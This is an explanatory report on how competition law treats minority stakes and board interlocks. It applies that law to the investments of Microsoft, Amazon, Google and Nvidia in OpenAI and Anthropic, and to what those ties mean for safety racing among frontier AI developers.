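# How competition law on minority stakes affects racing among frontier AI developers

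## What the law says about minority stakes and shared directors, and what racing means

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, exists to stop companies from weakening the rivalry between them. It is best known for targeting cartels and mergers, but it also applies when one company buys a minority stake in another, meaning a share too small to give it control, and the two remain separate businesses.

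Minority stakes matter in artificial intelligence because large technology companies that sell their own AI models, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google, hold them in frontier developers. A frontier developer is a company that trains general AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. This takes enormous amounts of money and computing power, and the large technology companies have provided a good part of both. They are strategic investors, meaning investors that also supply, buy from or compete with the company they invest in. Competition authorities worry that such investors make the market less competitive. Many people who work on AI safety have nearly the opposite worry, that developers compete so hard that they test too little and release models too soon. Stricter treatment of minority stakes might ease one of these problems and worsen the other, or it might do very little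 to either.

Suppose a cloud company buys 14% of an AI developer. It already rents the developer most of the computers the developer uses, and it also trains a model that competes with the developer's for the same customers. The shares carry no votes, but one of the cloud company's executives may attend the developer's board meetings as an observer. Has the cloud company broken any law, must it notify any authority, and will either company now compete less hard?

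### Profit, influence and information

The two federal agencies that enforce US merger law, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), issued joint Merger Guidelines in 2023 to explain how they decide which deals to challenge. *Guideline 11* covers partial ownership and describes three ways a stake can reduce competition, which are through the holder's share of profit, its influence over decisions, and its access to information.

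The profit channel works even if the two companies never speak. A stake that pays its holder a share of profits but gives no say in decisions is a silent financial interest. Before the purchase, the cloud company in the example cares about its own profit, π<sub>C</sub>. Afterwards it cares about π<sub>C</sub> + 0.14π<sub>D</sub>, where π<sub>D</sub> is the developer's profit. The 0.14 is the profit weight, λ, which is how much a company values one dollar of a rival's profit relative to one dollar of its own. Suppose the cloud company could spend $95 million on a feature that would bring in $100 million and reduce the developer's profit by $60 million. Without the stake, the company would build the feature and gain $5 million. With the stake, it would also lose 14% of $60 million, or $8.4 million, so it drops the feature. If the feature cost $80 million, the company would still build it, because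 the $20 million gain would exceed the $8.4 million loss. A 14% stake therefore stops only marginal projects. The developer's incentives do not change, because it owns no part of the cloud company and its λ is zero.

An investor gains influence through rights attached to its shares, such as appointing directors, shaping capital budgets and picking managers. It can use these rights to steer the developer away from the investor's own customers. The US Department of Justice and the FTC add that even a nonvoting interest may let its holder "prevent, delay, or discourage important competitive initiatives". A developer that needs further funding and data centres from its investor will probably listen to the investor even if the shares carry no votes.

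The third channel is information. The observer in the boardroom may hear release dates, training budgets and customer negotiations. Two companies that know each other's plans can more easily avoid competing hard, and the agencies worry most about coordination when information also flows back from the investor to the company it has invested in. But the agencies also mention that an investor can use the information to preempt the other company's plans. A cloud company that learns of a March launch may rush out its own model in February. Over time, the developer may see less reason to make bold moves if its investor can copy them immediately. Information can therefore slow both companies down or speed one of them up, which makes its effect on racing ambiguous.

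### The American rules

The main American statute is section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914. It prohibits a company from buying shares or assets if the result "may be to substantially lessen competition" or to move the market towards monopoly (quoted in Groza and Oudin, *Big Tech-Small AI Partnerships*). The statute sets no minimum percentage and does not require control. Because of the word "may", the government can act before the harm happens.

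The Supreme Court showed how far section 7 reaches in *United States v. du Pont* (1957). Between 1917 and 1919, the chemical company du Pont bought about 23% of General Motors. It later became the carmaker's main supplier of paint and a large supplier of fabrics. The government sued in 1949, arguing that the shareholding had won du Pont that business. The Court agreed that the stake broke section 7. In a passage that the US Department of Justice still cites, it held that section 7 covers a purchase of any amount of another company's shares, whether or not the two compete, once harm to competition is reasonably likely.

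Du Pont sold to a carmaker, much as a cloud company sells computing power to an AI developer, so a strategic investor cannot escape section 7 by arguing that it is a supplier and not a rival. The lawsuit came thirty years after the purchase, and the Court looked at the likely effect of the stake at the time of the suit, not only at the time of purchase. A stake in a small research company may therefore be harmless when the investor buys it but unlawful later, after the company has become one of a few leaders and the investor has built a competing product.

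Section 7 has an exception for investors who buy shares "solely for investment" and do not use them, "by voting or otherwise", to lessen competition substantially. In *du Pont* the Court treated this as a continuing condition, so the government may act whenever the holder starts using the stock in that way. A pension fund fits the exception easily, but the cloud company in the example fits it badly, since it supplies the developer, competes with it and sits in on its board meetings. Lawyers disagree about whether an investor is "using" its stock if it only collects its share of profits while competing a little less hard on its own account. The text of the statute does not settle the point.

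Later courts applied section 7 to stakes well short of full ownership. In its endnotes to Guideline 11, the US Department of Justice cites *Denver & Rio Grande*, a 1967 Supreme Court case, for concerns about a 20% investment. It also cites *Dairy Farmers of America*, a 2005 case in which a federal appeals court revived the government's challenge to a milk cooperative with interests in two competing dairies. The cooperative had given up its voting rights in one of the dairies, but the court held that an acquisition could lessen competition even without control or influence, so holding only nonvoting shares does not exempt an investor from section 7.

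Guideline 11 remained in effect after the change of administration. On 18 February 2025, the heads of both agencies announced that they would keep using the 2023 Guidelines, according to The Fashion Law's *Merger Guidelines*. Mondaq's *2023 Merger Guidelines Continue in Effect* quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying that they "are in effect and are the framework for this agency's merger-review analysis". As far as the public record shows, neither agency has replaced them since. The law firm Proskauer points out that the Guidelines do not bind courts, though judges have treated earlier versions as persuasive, and that the agencies had already lost merger challenges based on the same principles. Guideline 11 is therefore good evidence of what the agencies may investigate but weaker evidence of what a judge would forbid.

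Section 8 of the Clayton Act bans interlocks, in which the same person serves as a director or officer of two competing corporations. The agencies read "person" to include a firm, so two employees of one investor can also form an interlock if they sit on the boards of two competitors, one on each. The ban applies whether or not either company owns shares in the other, and the government does not have to show that the interlock harmed anyone.

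Section 8's ban applies only above certain sizes, which the FTC adjusts every year. In 2026 each corporation must have capital, surplus and undivided profits above roughly $54 million, as every frontier developer does. Small overlaps are exempt. The ban does not apply if either company's competing sales are below roughly $5.4 million or 2% of that company's total sales, or if each company's competing sales are below 4% of its own total. The percentage tests allow larger overlaps for larger companies. A technology company with $400 billion in annual sales could sell nearly $8 billion worth of AI models in competition with a developer, and section 8 would still allow one of its executives to sit on that developer's board.

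Section 8 names directors and officers, and a board observer with no vote is neither. The agencies can still review an observer seat under section 7 if it came with a share purchase, because Guideline 11 lists the right to observe board meetings among the rights that concern them.

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify both agencies of large purchases and then wait, usually for 30 days, before closing. The basic threshold in 2026 is $133.9 million, and a 14% stake in a frontier developer would be worth many times that. But the Act concerns *voting* securities, meaning shares that currently let their holder vote for directors. Nonvoting shares are exempt, as are notes and shares that carry no such vote yet but can convert into shares that do. An investor holding these convertible securities files only when it is about to convert them, which may be years after it paid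 for them. Convertible preferred shares that already vote for directors are not exempt. If the developer is a partnership or a limited liability company instead of a corporation, a buyer has to file only if it gains a right to at least half the profits, or at least half the assets on dissolution.

Holdings of up to 10% of the voting shares are also exempt from filing if the buyer acquires them solely for investment. The FTC has long regarded competing with the company as inconsistent with that purpose, so the cloud company could not rely on this exemption even with a smaller stake. These exemptions don't change the reach of section 7, but they do affect what the agencies know in advance, which matters in a fast-moving industry. A cloud company can put billions of dollars into a rival through nonvoting shares without filing anything, and the agencies then have to discover the deal themselves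 and challenge it after it has closed.

To learn more about such links, the agencies introduced a longer merger notification form in February 2025. It asked buyers about minority holders and about directors who also served at companies in the target's line of business. A federal judge in Texas struck the form down. In *After Overhaul Nixed, FTC, DOJ Mull New Merger Rulemaking*, Koenig (2026) reported in March 2026 that the agencies were seeking public comment while they considered a new rulemaking to replace the roughly 50-year-old form, which they consider insufficient.

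### Europe and the United Kingdom

European authorities mostly start by asking whether the buyer has acquired enough influence to give them jurisdiction, and only then ask how the purchase affects competition. American law skips the first question. The EU, the UK and Germany each set a different threshold for influence.

| Law | What brings a stake under review | Percentage | The 14% stake with an observer |
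|---|---|---|---|
| US, Clayton Act section 7 | A likely substantial lessening of competition | None | Within reach |
| EU, Merger Regulation | Possibility of decisive influence | None fixed | Outside, unless other links add up to control |
| UK, merger rules | Material influence | Generally 25%, lower with other links | Possibly within reach |
| Germany, merger rules | 25% of shares, or competitively significant influence | No floor for the influence test | Possibly within reach |

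Under the EU's merger rules, set out in the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2004), the European Commission may review a deal only if it brings a lasting change of control. Article 3 defines control as rights, contracts or other means that "confer the possibility of exercising decisive influence", wording that EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2002)711* (2002) reproduces from the original proposal. A passive 14% stake does not confer that possibility. If nobody acquires control, the Commission cannot consider harm under the merger rules, however strong the effect on competition might be.

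A supply contract can strengthen the case that a minority shareholder has control. Under an older Commission notice, reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, very important long-term supply agreements or credit can amount to control in exceptional circumstances when "coupled with structural links". Groza and Oudin give the example of *Sollac/BAMESA*, where the Commission found that a shareholder with 30% had control, partly because it supplied key inputs and had far more economic power than the other shareholders. A developer that depends on its investor's computers looks somewhat like BAMESA. But Groza and Oudin think it a stretch to find that one nonvoting observer can control a board, and the Commission decided that Microsoft did not control OpenAI.

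The European Commission has known about the gap since at least 2013. *Towards more effective EU merger control* (European Commission, 2013) includes an annex on non-controlling stakes. A follow-up paper (European Commission, 2014) reported around 70 responses to the consultation on whether to extend the merger rules to these stakes, but the extension never became law.

The change that came in 2026 applies only when there is a merger to review. Under draft guidelines that the Commission published on 30 April, a non-controlling stake can on its own support a finding that a merger harms competition, according to Houthoff's *Unpacking the EU’s Draft Revised Merger Guidelines* (2026). Van Nieuwenborgh's *A New Playbook For M&A In The EU* (2026) explains that the draft covers cases where one of the merging companies already holds a stake in a competitor. If the cloud company bought a second AI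 developer outright, the Commission could weigh its 14% stake in the first, but the purchase of that 14% would still escape review. The draft also sets aside stakes below 5%, unless they come with extra rights or links. The Commission adopted the final guidelines on 7 December 2026 for mergers notified from 1 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026). That report focuses on start-ups and innovation and does not mention the 5% figure, so it is safest to attribute the figure only to the draft.

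Outside merger control, the EU's general ban on anticompetitive agreements can apply to what companies do with a stake. In June 2025 the Commission fined the food-delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million for a cartel that developed while Delivery Hero held a minority stake in Glovo. The two had exchanged sensitive information, agreed not to poach each other's staff and divided up national markets. But the ban would not cover the profit channel, which involves no agreement or exchange of information.

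The threshold is lower in Britain, where the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) may review a deal that gives the buyer material influence, provided that the deal also meets a test of UK turnover or share of supply. Macfarlanes' *Refining the UK competition regime* treats material influence as the minimum for a merger review. Willkie's *Government proposes reset of the UK's competition regime* (2026) says that it usually requires a stake of 25% or more, or less if the buyer also has, for example, a board seat. The government now wants to replace this open-ended test with a closed list of factors, one of which, according to Conventus Law, is a shareholding of at least 15%. The cloud company's stake would fall one percentage point short, but the list also includes commercial arrangements and access to confidential strategic information, and the company has both. The lawyers at Macfarlanes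 doubt that the list would narrow the test much, and think that the CMA could still have opened its inquiries into AI partnerships under it (Mondaq, *Refining the UK competition regime*). In May 2026 the King's Speech announced a Competition Reform Bill, through which the government intends to continue these reforms, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead*.

Germany's merger law reaches smaller holdings. It covers any purchase that takes a holding to 25% of a company's capital or votes, and below 25% it covers any link that gives the buyer "competitively significant influence", with no minimum percentage. In 2008 the German authority, the Bundeskartellamt, ordered the Austrian group A-TEC to undo its purchase of 13.75% of Norddeutsche Affinerie, a competing copper producer. So few of the other shareholders attended general meetings that the stake worked like a blocking minority.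 It was almost the same size as the cloud company's holding in the example, but A-TEC's shares carried votes, unlike the cloud company's.

### Racing and the three outcomes

Racing means developing or releasing faster, or with less safety work, than a company would choose if its rivals slowed too. For example, a developer is racing if it tests a new model for five weeks because a rival is about to launch, when it would test for twelve if it were confident that its rivals would do the same. A developer that would test for five weeks whatever its rivals did may be reckless, but it is not racing, and no change in its relations with rivals will slow it down. Most of the evidence on racing is indirect because nobody can directly observe how long a developer would test if its rivals slowed too.

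Competition law could affect racing by changing three things: the number of frontier developers, safety coordination, and competitive pressure. Safety coordination means rivals sharing safety information, setting common safety standards, or agreeing to slow down. A separate body of law governs what rivals may agree. Competitive pressure is what each developer loses by being slower than the others. Racing should increase with competitive pressure and decrease with safety coordination. The effect of a change in the number of developers is harder to guess, since two closely matched companies may race harder than five that are spread out.

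These outcomes don't always change together. Suppose an authority orders the cloud company to sell its 14%, and a pension fund buys the shares. The number of developers stays the same. The cloud company's profit weight on the developer falls from 0.14 to zero, so it competes slightly harder. The observer leaves the boardroom, so the two companies lose one way they might have shared information about a dangerous capability. Pressure has increased and coordination has become harder, and both changes favour racing.

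If instead no pension fund appears, because nobody without a cloud business will put in that much money and computing power, the developer cannot pay for its next model and drops away from the frontier. The remaining companies then have one fewer rival, and any agreement to slow down needs one fewer party. Racing might well ease, though customers would have less choice. The authority gave the same order in both cases, but its effect on racing depended on whether anyone else could replace the strategic investor's money and computing power.

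## Who holds stakes in frontier AI developers, and with what rights

Amazon and Google resemble the cloud company in the example. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. The sale left Amazon with 14.6% of the company and Google with 13.4%, according to the final prospectus, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Both rent computers to Anthropic, resell Claude to their own cloud customers and build models that compete with it.

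Microsoft is the largest corporate investor in OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In 2026 OpenAI also took money from Amazon and from Nvidia, whose chips most developers train on. All three investors also own shares in Anthropic. Economists call it common ownership when one investor holds shares in several competing companies, and cross-ownership when a company holds shares in its own competitor. Amazon and Microsoft do both, since each owns shares in OpenAI and Anthropic and sells its own models.

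These were the main stakes of strategic investors in the two developers at the start of December 2026:

| Holder | Developer | Size of stake | Votes and board rights | Supply contract | Builds rival models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 27% in March 2026, probably less now | OpenAI's Foundation appoints the board; no observer since 2024 | Cloud computing | Yes |
| Amazon | OpenAI | $15 billion at first, up to $50 billion | Foundation appoints the board | Two gigawatts of computing | Yes |
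| Nvidia | OpenAI | $30 billion | Foundation appoints the board | Five gigawatts of computing on Nvidia systems | Yes, mostly smaller open models |
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.6%, or 23.6% if all its notes convert | No votes | At least $110 billion by 2036 | Yes |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.4% | No votes | At least $121.3 billion by 2033 | Yes |
| Nvidia | Anthropic | 0.91%, bought for $10 billion | No votes | Chips | Yes, mostly smaller open models |
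| Microsoft | Anthropic | 0.09%, bought for $1 billion | No votes | At least $47.2 billion by 2033 | Yes |
| AMD, Broadcom, Micron, TSMC | Anthropic | 0.46% together, bought for $5 billion | No votes | Chips, memory and leased equipment | No |

Google may also own part of a third developer, xAI, which makes the Grok models. Google bought a stake in the rocket company SpaceX in 2015, and SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026, so any SpaceX shares Google has kept give it an indirect stake in xAI.

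### Anthropic's shares without votes

Public investors in Anthropic received Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Amazon, Google and the other suppliers hold Class N shares, which carry the same economic rights but no vote except where the law requires one. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of Class N as "primarily strategic business partners". If one of them sells to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally convert to Class A. So if an authority ordered Amazon to sell, unaffiliated buyers would generally gain votes that Amazon never had.

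Voting shares would not have given Amazon control in any case. Anthropic's seven founders hold, through a company they own, a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects the majority of the directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and that, together with the employees, they can overrule the trust. An investor with 14.6% gave up little by forgoing its votes, and buying nonvoting shares requires no filing under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act.

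Amazon's financial interest is considerably larger than 14.6%, because it invested partly through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, used the terms in the final prospectus to calculate that the notes, with a face value of $6.2 billion, convert into about 1.84 billion shares at roughly $3.37 each. At the $83 a share the public paid, the claim is worth about $152.8 billion.

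Anthropic issued only 293 million of those shares at the offering. The contract bars any conversion that would take Amazon above 12% of Anthropic, and Amazon chose not to waive this limit. Amazon's 14.6% already exceeds 12%, so the limit is presumably measured against a wider share count that includes shares Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. The remaining notes can convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the limit, and Anthropic repays in cash whatever is left at maturity. If all the notes converted at once, Amazon would own 23.6%. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) and some other earlier reports give slightly higher numbers because they rely on the preliminary prospectus. The actual percentages are now slightly lower than those in the final prospectus because the banks that ran the sale used their option to buy another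 147 million shares.

The limit restricts Amazon's share ownership much more than its gains when Anthropic does well. The notes convert into a fixed number of shares, so their value already rises and falls with the share price. So for the profit channel, 23.6% is the better estimate of Amazon's interest. An authority that counted only issued shares would miss more than a third of that interest.

Google has a similar limit. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reported that court documents showed a contractual ceiling of 15%. According to EconoTimes, if Google's latest purchase had taken it over the threshold in its agreement, it would have received fewer shares and put the rest of the money into a note. Google could therefore have invested the full $10 billion either way.

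In April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, $10 billion of it immediately. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports, based on contracts filed with Anthropic's prospectus, that Google can tie the other $30 billion to revenue targets. Anthropic redacted the targets. A developer that must reach a certain revenue to receive its next funding has a reason to release products early. It would have that reason even if every rival slowed down, so this is not racing in the strict sense, but it could make an agreement to slow down harder to keep.

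### The $26 billion from suppliers

Alongside the public offering, seven companies that supply Anthropic bought $26 billion of Class N shares at the same price of $83. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the sale had closed. Google and Nvidia paid $10 billion each, the chip designer AMD $2.5 billion, and Broadcom, the memory maker Micron and Microsoft $1 billion each. An arm of TSMC, which manufactures most advanced AI chips, paid $500 million. Together, these shares amount to only 2.37% of the company, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

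Microsoft's 0.09% stake in Anthropic is too small to affect how hard Microsoft competes. The supply contract matters much more, because Anthropic owes Microsoft at least $47.2 billion by June 2033. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic must also spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, "regardless of actual usage". Both are larger shareholders than Microsoft, with Google having invested about $33 billion in total and Amazon about $18 billion. Some of Anthropic's spending will cover the cost of providing the computing, but each company still has a large supply business that depends on Anthropic staying solvent and growing, even when Claude takes customers from the supplier's own models.

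Broadcom's financial ties to Anthropic consist mostly of lending. Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic for about $125.2 billion over five years, and Rijo found that it has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes in place of rent. The notes carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt every quarter instead of paying it. Broadcom therefore has far more than its $1 billion of shares at stake in Anthropic's survival, and a rule about minority stakes would not cover most of that exposure.

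Anthropic also depends on the cloud companies to sell its models. About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the online marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which let customers buy Claude through their existing cloud accounts. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these companies can see its prices and commercial terms, and that they may put their own computing needs first. It describes the three as "our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". The warning confirms that the cloud companies could do these things, but it isn't evidence that they have, because companies selling shares list nearly every conceivable risk, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

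### Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia in OpenAI

Microsoft's share of OpenAI has fallen as other investors have come in. Excluding the effect of the latest funding rounds, it held 32.5%, according to the accounting writer McKenna. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business arm as a for-profit public benefit corporation, and Fortune (2025) reported that this left Microsoft with 27%, worth around $135 billion. Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032 but lost its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation was left with 26%. It owns slightly less than Microsoft but appoints the board (Pritchard, *Who Owns ChatGPT?*, 2026).

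The 27% figure is probably out of date. It still appears in Microsoft's accounts for the end of March 2026, which om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026) analyses, and Parameter (2026) gave 26.79% in May. But around the end of March OpenAI completed a $122 billion funding round at a valuation of $852 billion. That investment would buy about 14% of the company and dilute a 27% holder who bought nothing to about 23%. Microsoft took part, according to Verdict, but was not one of the largest investors. OpenAI's own figures also suggest dilution, since it valued its Foundation's stake at over $180 billion after the new investment, or roughly 21% of $852 billion, down from 26%. Microsoft's stake is therefore likely to be between 23% and 27%, depending on how much of the new money has arrived.

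Microsoft earns revenue from OpenAI as a supplier, whether or not its percentage stake falls. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the three months to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. That was more than Microsoft earned from either Xbox or search and advertising.

Amazon made the largest commitment in the $122 billion round. It agreed to invest $50 billion, but $35 billion depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). The Information reported that Amazon was paying the other $15 billion first. At the round's valuation, Amazon would get a little under 2% of OpenAI for $15 billion and nearly 6% for the full $50 billion. The condition resembles Google's revenue targets for Anthropic because each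 developer receives the rest of the money only if it makes further progress.

OpenAI also agreed to use two gigawatts of computing on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. Particle.news' *Leak of OpenAI Cap Table Highlights Microsoft’s Big Stake* reports that Amazon became the only outside cloud company to offer Frontier, OpenAI's platform for business agents, while Microsoft kept exclusive rights over the service that lets other companies' software call OpenAI's models. So two of OpenAI's shareholders compete to sell its products, and both also sell rival models.

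Nvidia put $30 billion into the same round, or about 3.5% of OpenAI at the round's valuation. OpenAI agreed to use three gigawatts of Nvidia computing for inference (running finished models for users) and two gigawatts for training new models. Nvidia has also invested in xAI and in the French developer Mistral. Its position differs from the cloud companies' because it earns far more from chips than from models. It gains a great deal if all its customers keep buying, but little if one beats another. Of all the investors in the table, Nvidia has perhaps the least reason to want developers to slow down together.

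OpenAI now has many suppliers, not all of which own part of it. Its cloud providers include Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, CoreWeave and Google, according to Converge Digest. Google thus rents computers to OpenAI, competes with it and owns a large stake in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. Merger law treats each shareholding separately and has no obvious way to deal with this combination of ties.

### What the FTC found in the contracts

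In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to provide information about their partnerships. Its staff summarised the material a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The report remains the best public account of these contracts, though the staff blacked out many passages and often did not name the company concerned. It covers information up to September 2024, and the staff took no view on whether anyone had broken the law.

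At least one of the three partnerships let the cloud company's senior executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one required the developer to give its investor advance notice of important decisions. The staff add that investors used these rights to varying degrees. Advance notice is a weaker right than a vote, but it can be more useful to an investor that competes with the developer, because the investor learns of the developer's plans in time to react.

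Several contracts limited what the developer could do with other cloud companies. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and in 2020 it announced a supercomputer it had built for OpenAI alone. One cloud company wrote that it had sought "parity", meaning the same models at the same time, with the same features and at comparable prices. In at least one case, the developer could not release a new model through its own service before the model was available on its investor's cloud, or keep substantially better models for its own customers.

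A parity clause directly affects release dates, because the investor needs enough notice to prepare for a launch and the developer may have to wait until the investor's engineers are ready. This could delay a launch slightly, but the extra time is for setting up another sales channel and does not necessarily include more safety testing.

Much of the money came back to the investors as spending on their cloud services, which the FTC staff call circular spending. Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic by the time of the study, and Anthropic had committed to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud. Amazon had invested $8 billion in two equal installments, and Anthropic had committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud, not counting any commitment made in return for the second installment. The staff found internal documents suggesting that several of the companies saw the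 investments and the cloud contracts as linked. One list of reasons for a partnership began with the opportunity to win a large cloud commitment. One cloud company had, however, claimed publicly that separate teams negotiated the investment and the cloud contract.

Circular spending makes these investments less risky for cloud companies than they look. One cloud company reasoned that if the developer it had invested in ran out of money, it could rent the equipment to others or use it itself. A pension fund investing the same amount would have no data centre to rent out or use, so it would probably ask for better terms. This doesn't settle whether developers could have raised the money elsewhere.

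The information rights went further than an ordinary minority shareholder would expect. One cloud company received weekly data on its partner's revenue, along with updates on customers. At least one partnership placed employees of one company inside the other, and one respondent called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology and know-how. At least one cloud company had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. One of the companies' documents mentions the risk of an investor "cloning" its partner's research.

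The FTC's documents also contain two opposite views of what such a partnership is for. One cloud company treated it as a "bridge" that would keep it in the market until its own models were good enough. Executives at a meeting in one cloud company agreed that it made little sense to spend twice on generative AI when they had already invested in a developer. An investor with the first view uses its stake to become another competitor at the frontier, while one with the second holds back, which is closer to the behavior expected from the profit channel. All three cloud companies still went on to build their own models, so any reluctance to spend twice did not keep them out of the market, though it may have limited how much they spent.

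Some of these terms have since loosened. Microsoft's exclusivity ended in 2025, and Anthropic now has large commitments to three cloud companies instead of two. These changes make it harder for any one investor to threaten a developer with the loss of computing power, and they also mean that more rivals have commercial dealings with each developer.

### Microsoft's influence over OpenAI

Microsoft had both financial and strategic reasons to invest. It projected a return of about $92 billion on its $13 billion, according to court filings reported by Parameter and made public in May 2026 during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. FTC staff give the same figure as the reported cap on the profits that OpenAI would allocate to Microsoft, so the projection appears to assume that Microsoft would reach the cap.

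The strategic reason for investing was fear of falling behind. In June 2019, a month before Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed chief executive Satya Nadella and Bill Gates that the company was years behind its competitors in the scale of its machine learning. The email became public in the US government's search case against Google. One cloud company gave the FTC a document that similarly argued that if it waited for its own models to mature, it would miss the chance to learn how to build and run such systems. On this evidence, Microsoft took the OpenAI stake at least partly to compete harder with Google.

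The clearest test of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI began on 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft had no seat on the board and no vote on the decision. Within three days, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman would join Microsoft to lead a new research group, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him unless the board resigned. Altman was back in his job within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

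Nadella said in an interview that same week, which the FTC staff quote, that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". Microsoft had a licence to the technology, the computers to run it and enough money to hire everyone who had built it, which made the employees' threat believable. The employees had their own reasons to want Altman back, including a planned sale of their shares that was at risk, and they might have revolted without Microsoft's help. But few other companies could have offered them somewhere to continue the same work.

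Afterwards Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership. A spokesperson said that Microsoft would continue to receive information from OpenAI through regular stakeholder meetings. Earlier, the investor Reid Hoffman had sat on both companies' boards for more than three years, until he left OpenAI's in March 2023.

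Microsoft's power in November 2023 came almost entirely from the licence, the computing contract and the job offers, rather than from rights attached to its shares. An order to sell the stake would have left all three in place unless it also covered the contracts. However, Microsoft might never have obtained such a generous licence without investing.

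## What competition authorities have done about these stakes and board seats

Microsoft's part in Sam Altman's return to OpenAI led to the most thorough review by a competition authority of any of these stakes. Britain's CMA opened its inquiry on 8 December 2023, three weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and decided the case on 5 March 2025. It found that Microsoft had a great deal of influence over OpenAI, but that the merger rules gave the CMA no power to intervene. Authorities in Germany, Brussels and Brazil examined this partnership or similar ones, and the FTC studied three such partnerships. No authority is known to have ordered a company to sell or reduce a minority stake in a frontier developer.

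### Microsoft and OpenAI in the UK

British merger law has three levels of control. An investor with material influence can affect a company's policy, one with de facto control can determine it, and one with legal control has enough votes to determine it. Macfarlanes explain that an investor that moves up a level can face a new review, even if it bought its first shares years earlier.

Microsoft acknowledged during the inquiry that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, according to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). The admission did Microsoft no harm, because the CMA has only four months to act after a merger takes place or the important facts come out, and it was far too late to review the 2019 investment. CMA staff had not thought that investment worth investigating at the time, because OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. Microsoft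 briefed them again in February 2023, just after it had agreed to invest another $10 billion. They did not investigate that deal either, because they thought Microsoft probably had material influence already and the new contracts had not changed its position. By the time of the inquiry, the CMA could act only if Microsoft had gone from material influence to de facto control.

OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control over it. In September 2024, it instead described Microsoft's hold over five critical inputs, which the CMA redacted from the published text, and gave examples of Microsoft using them as leverage. OpenAI was by then seeking looser terms from Microsoft, so it had a reason to stress its dependence. But the CMA had also read internal documents from both companies, which supported much of the later account.

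Microsoft had few formal rights over OpenAI's management. It could not appoint a director, and its vetoes were mostly the kind any large financial investor gets. But its executives were in regular contact with OpenAI's, and the CMA saw instances, redacted in the published text, where Microsoft used its position as the largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy.

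The CMA concluded that Microsoft influenced events at OpenAI in November 2023 but did not drive them. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for reasons unrelated to Microsoft, and gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice before announcing the decision. The CMA accepted that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's job offers. But OpenAI's own staff and executives had organised the petition, and the CMA found that Microsoft was consulted about the proposed new board only indirectly, through Altman, and did not have the decisive say.

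Microsoft's supply of computing gave it more influence over OpenAI. It had been OpenAI's only supplier for years, while OpenAI's demand grew rapidly. The CMA found that this allowed Microsoft to put significant pressure on OpenAI, and that the exclusivity had made it harder for OpenAI to work with some companies that used other clouds.

Microsoft also had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology, and the contracts restricted how OpenAI could sell it. In the first half of 2023, OpenAI approached Microsoft about collaborating with a software company that competed with a Microsoft product. This did not go ahead, though the CMA does not say in the public text that Microsoft stopped it. Around the same time, Apple asked OpenAI about building ChatGPT into its devices, and Microsoft seems to have been content to let that deal happen.

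The CMA weighed this against evidence that OpenAI could find money and computers elsewhere. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, and arranged a $4.4 billion credit line with a group of banks. On 21 January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply new computing capacity in return for a right of first refusal, meaning that OpenAI had to offer it the business first. Microsoft also let OpenAI build extra capacity with others, mainly for research and training. OpenAI used this freedom to start Stargate, a data-centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion. Microsoft kept its exclusive right to host the service through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models.

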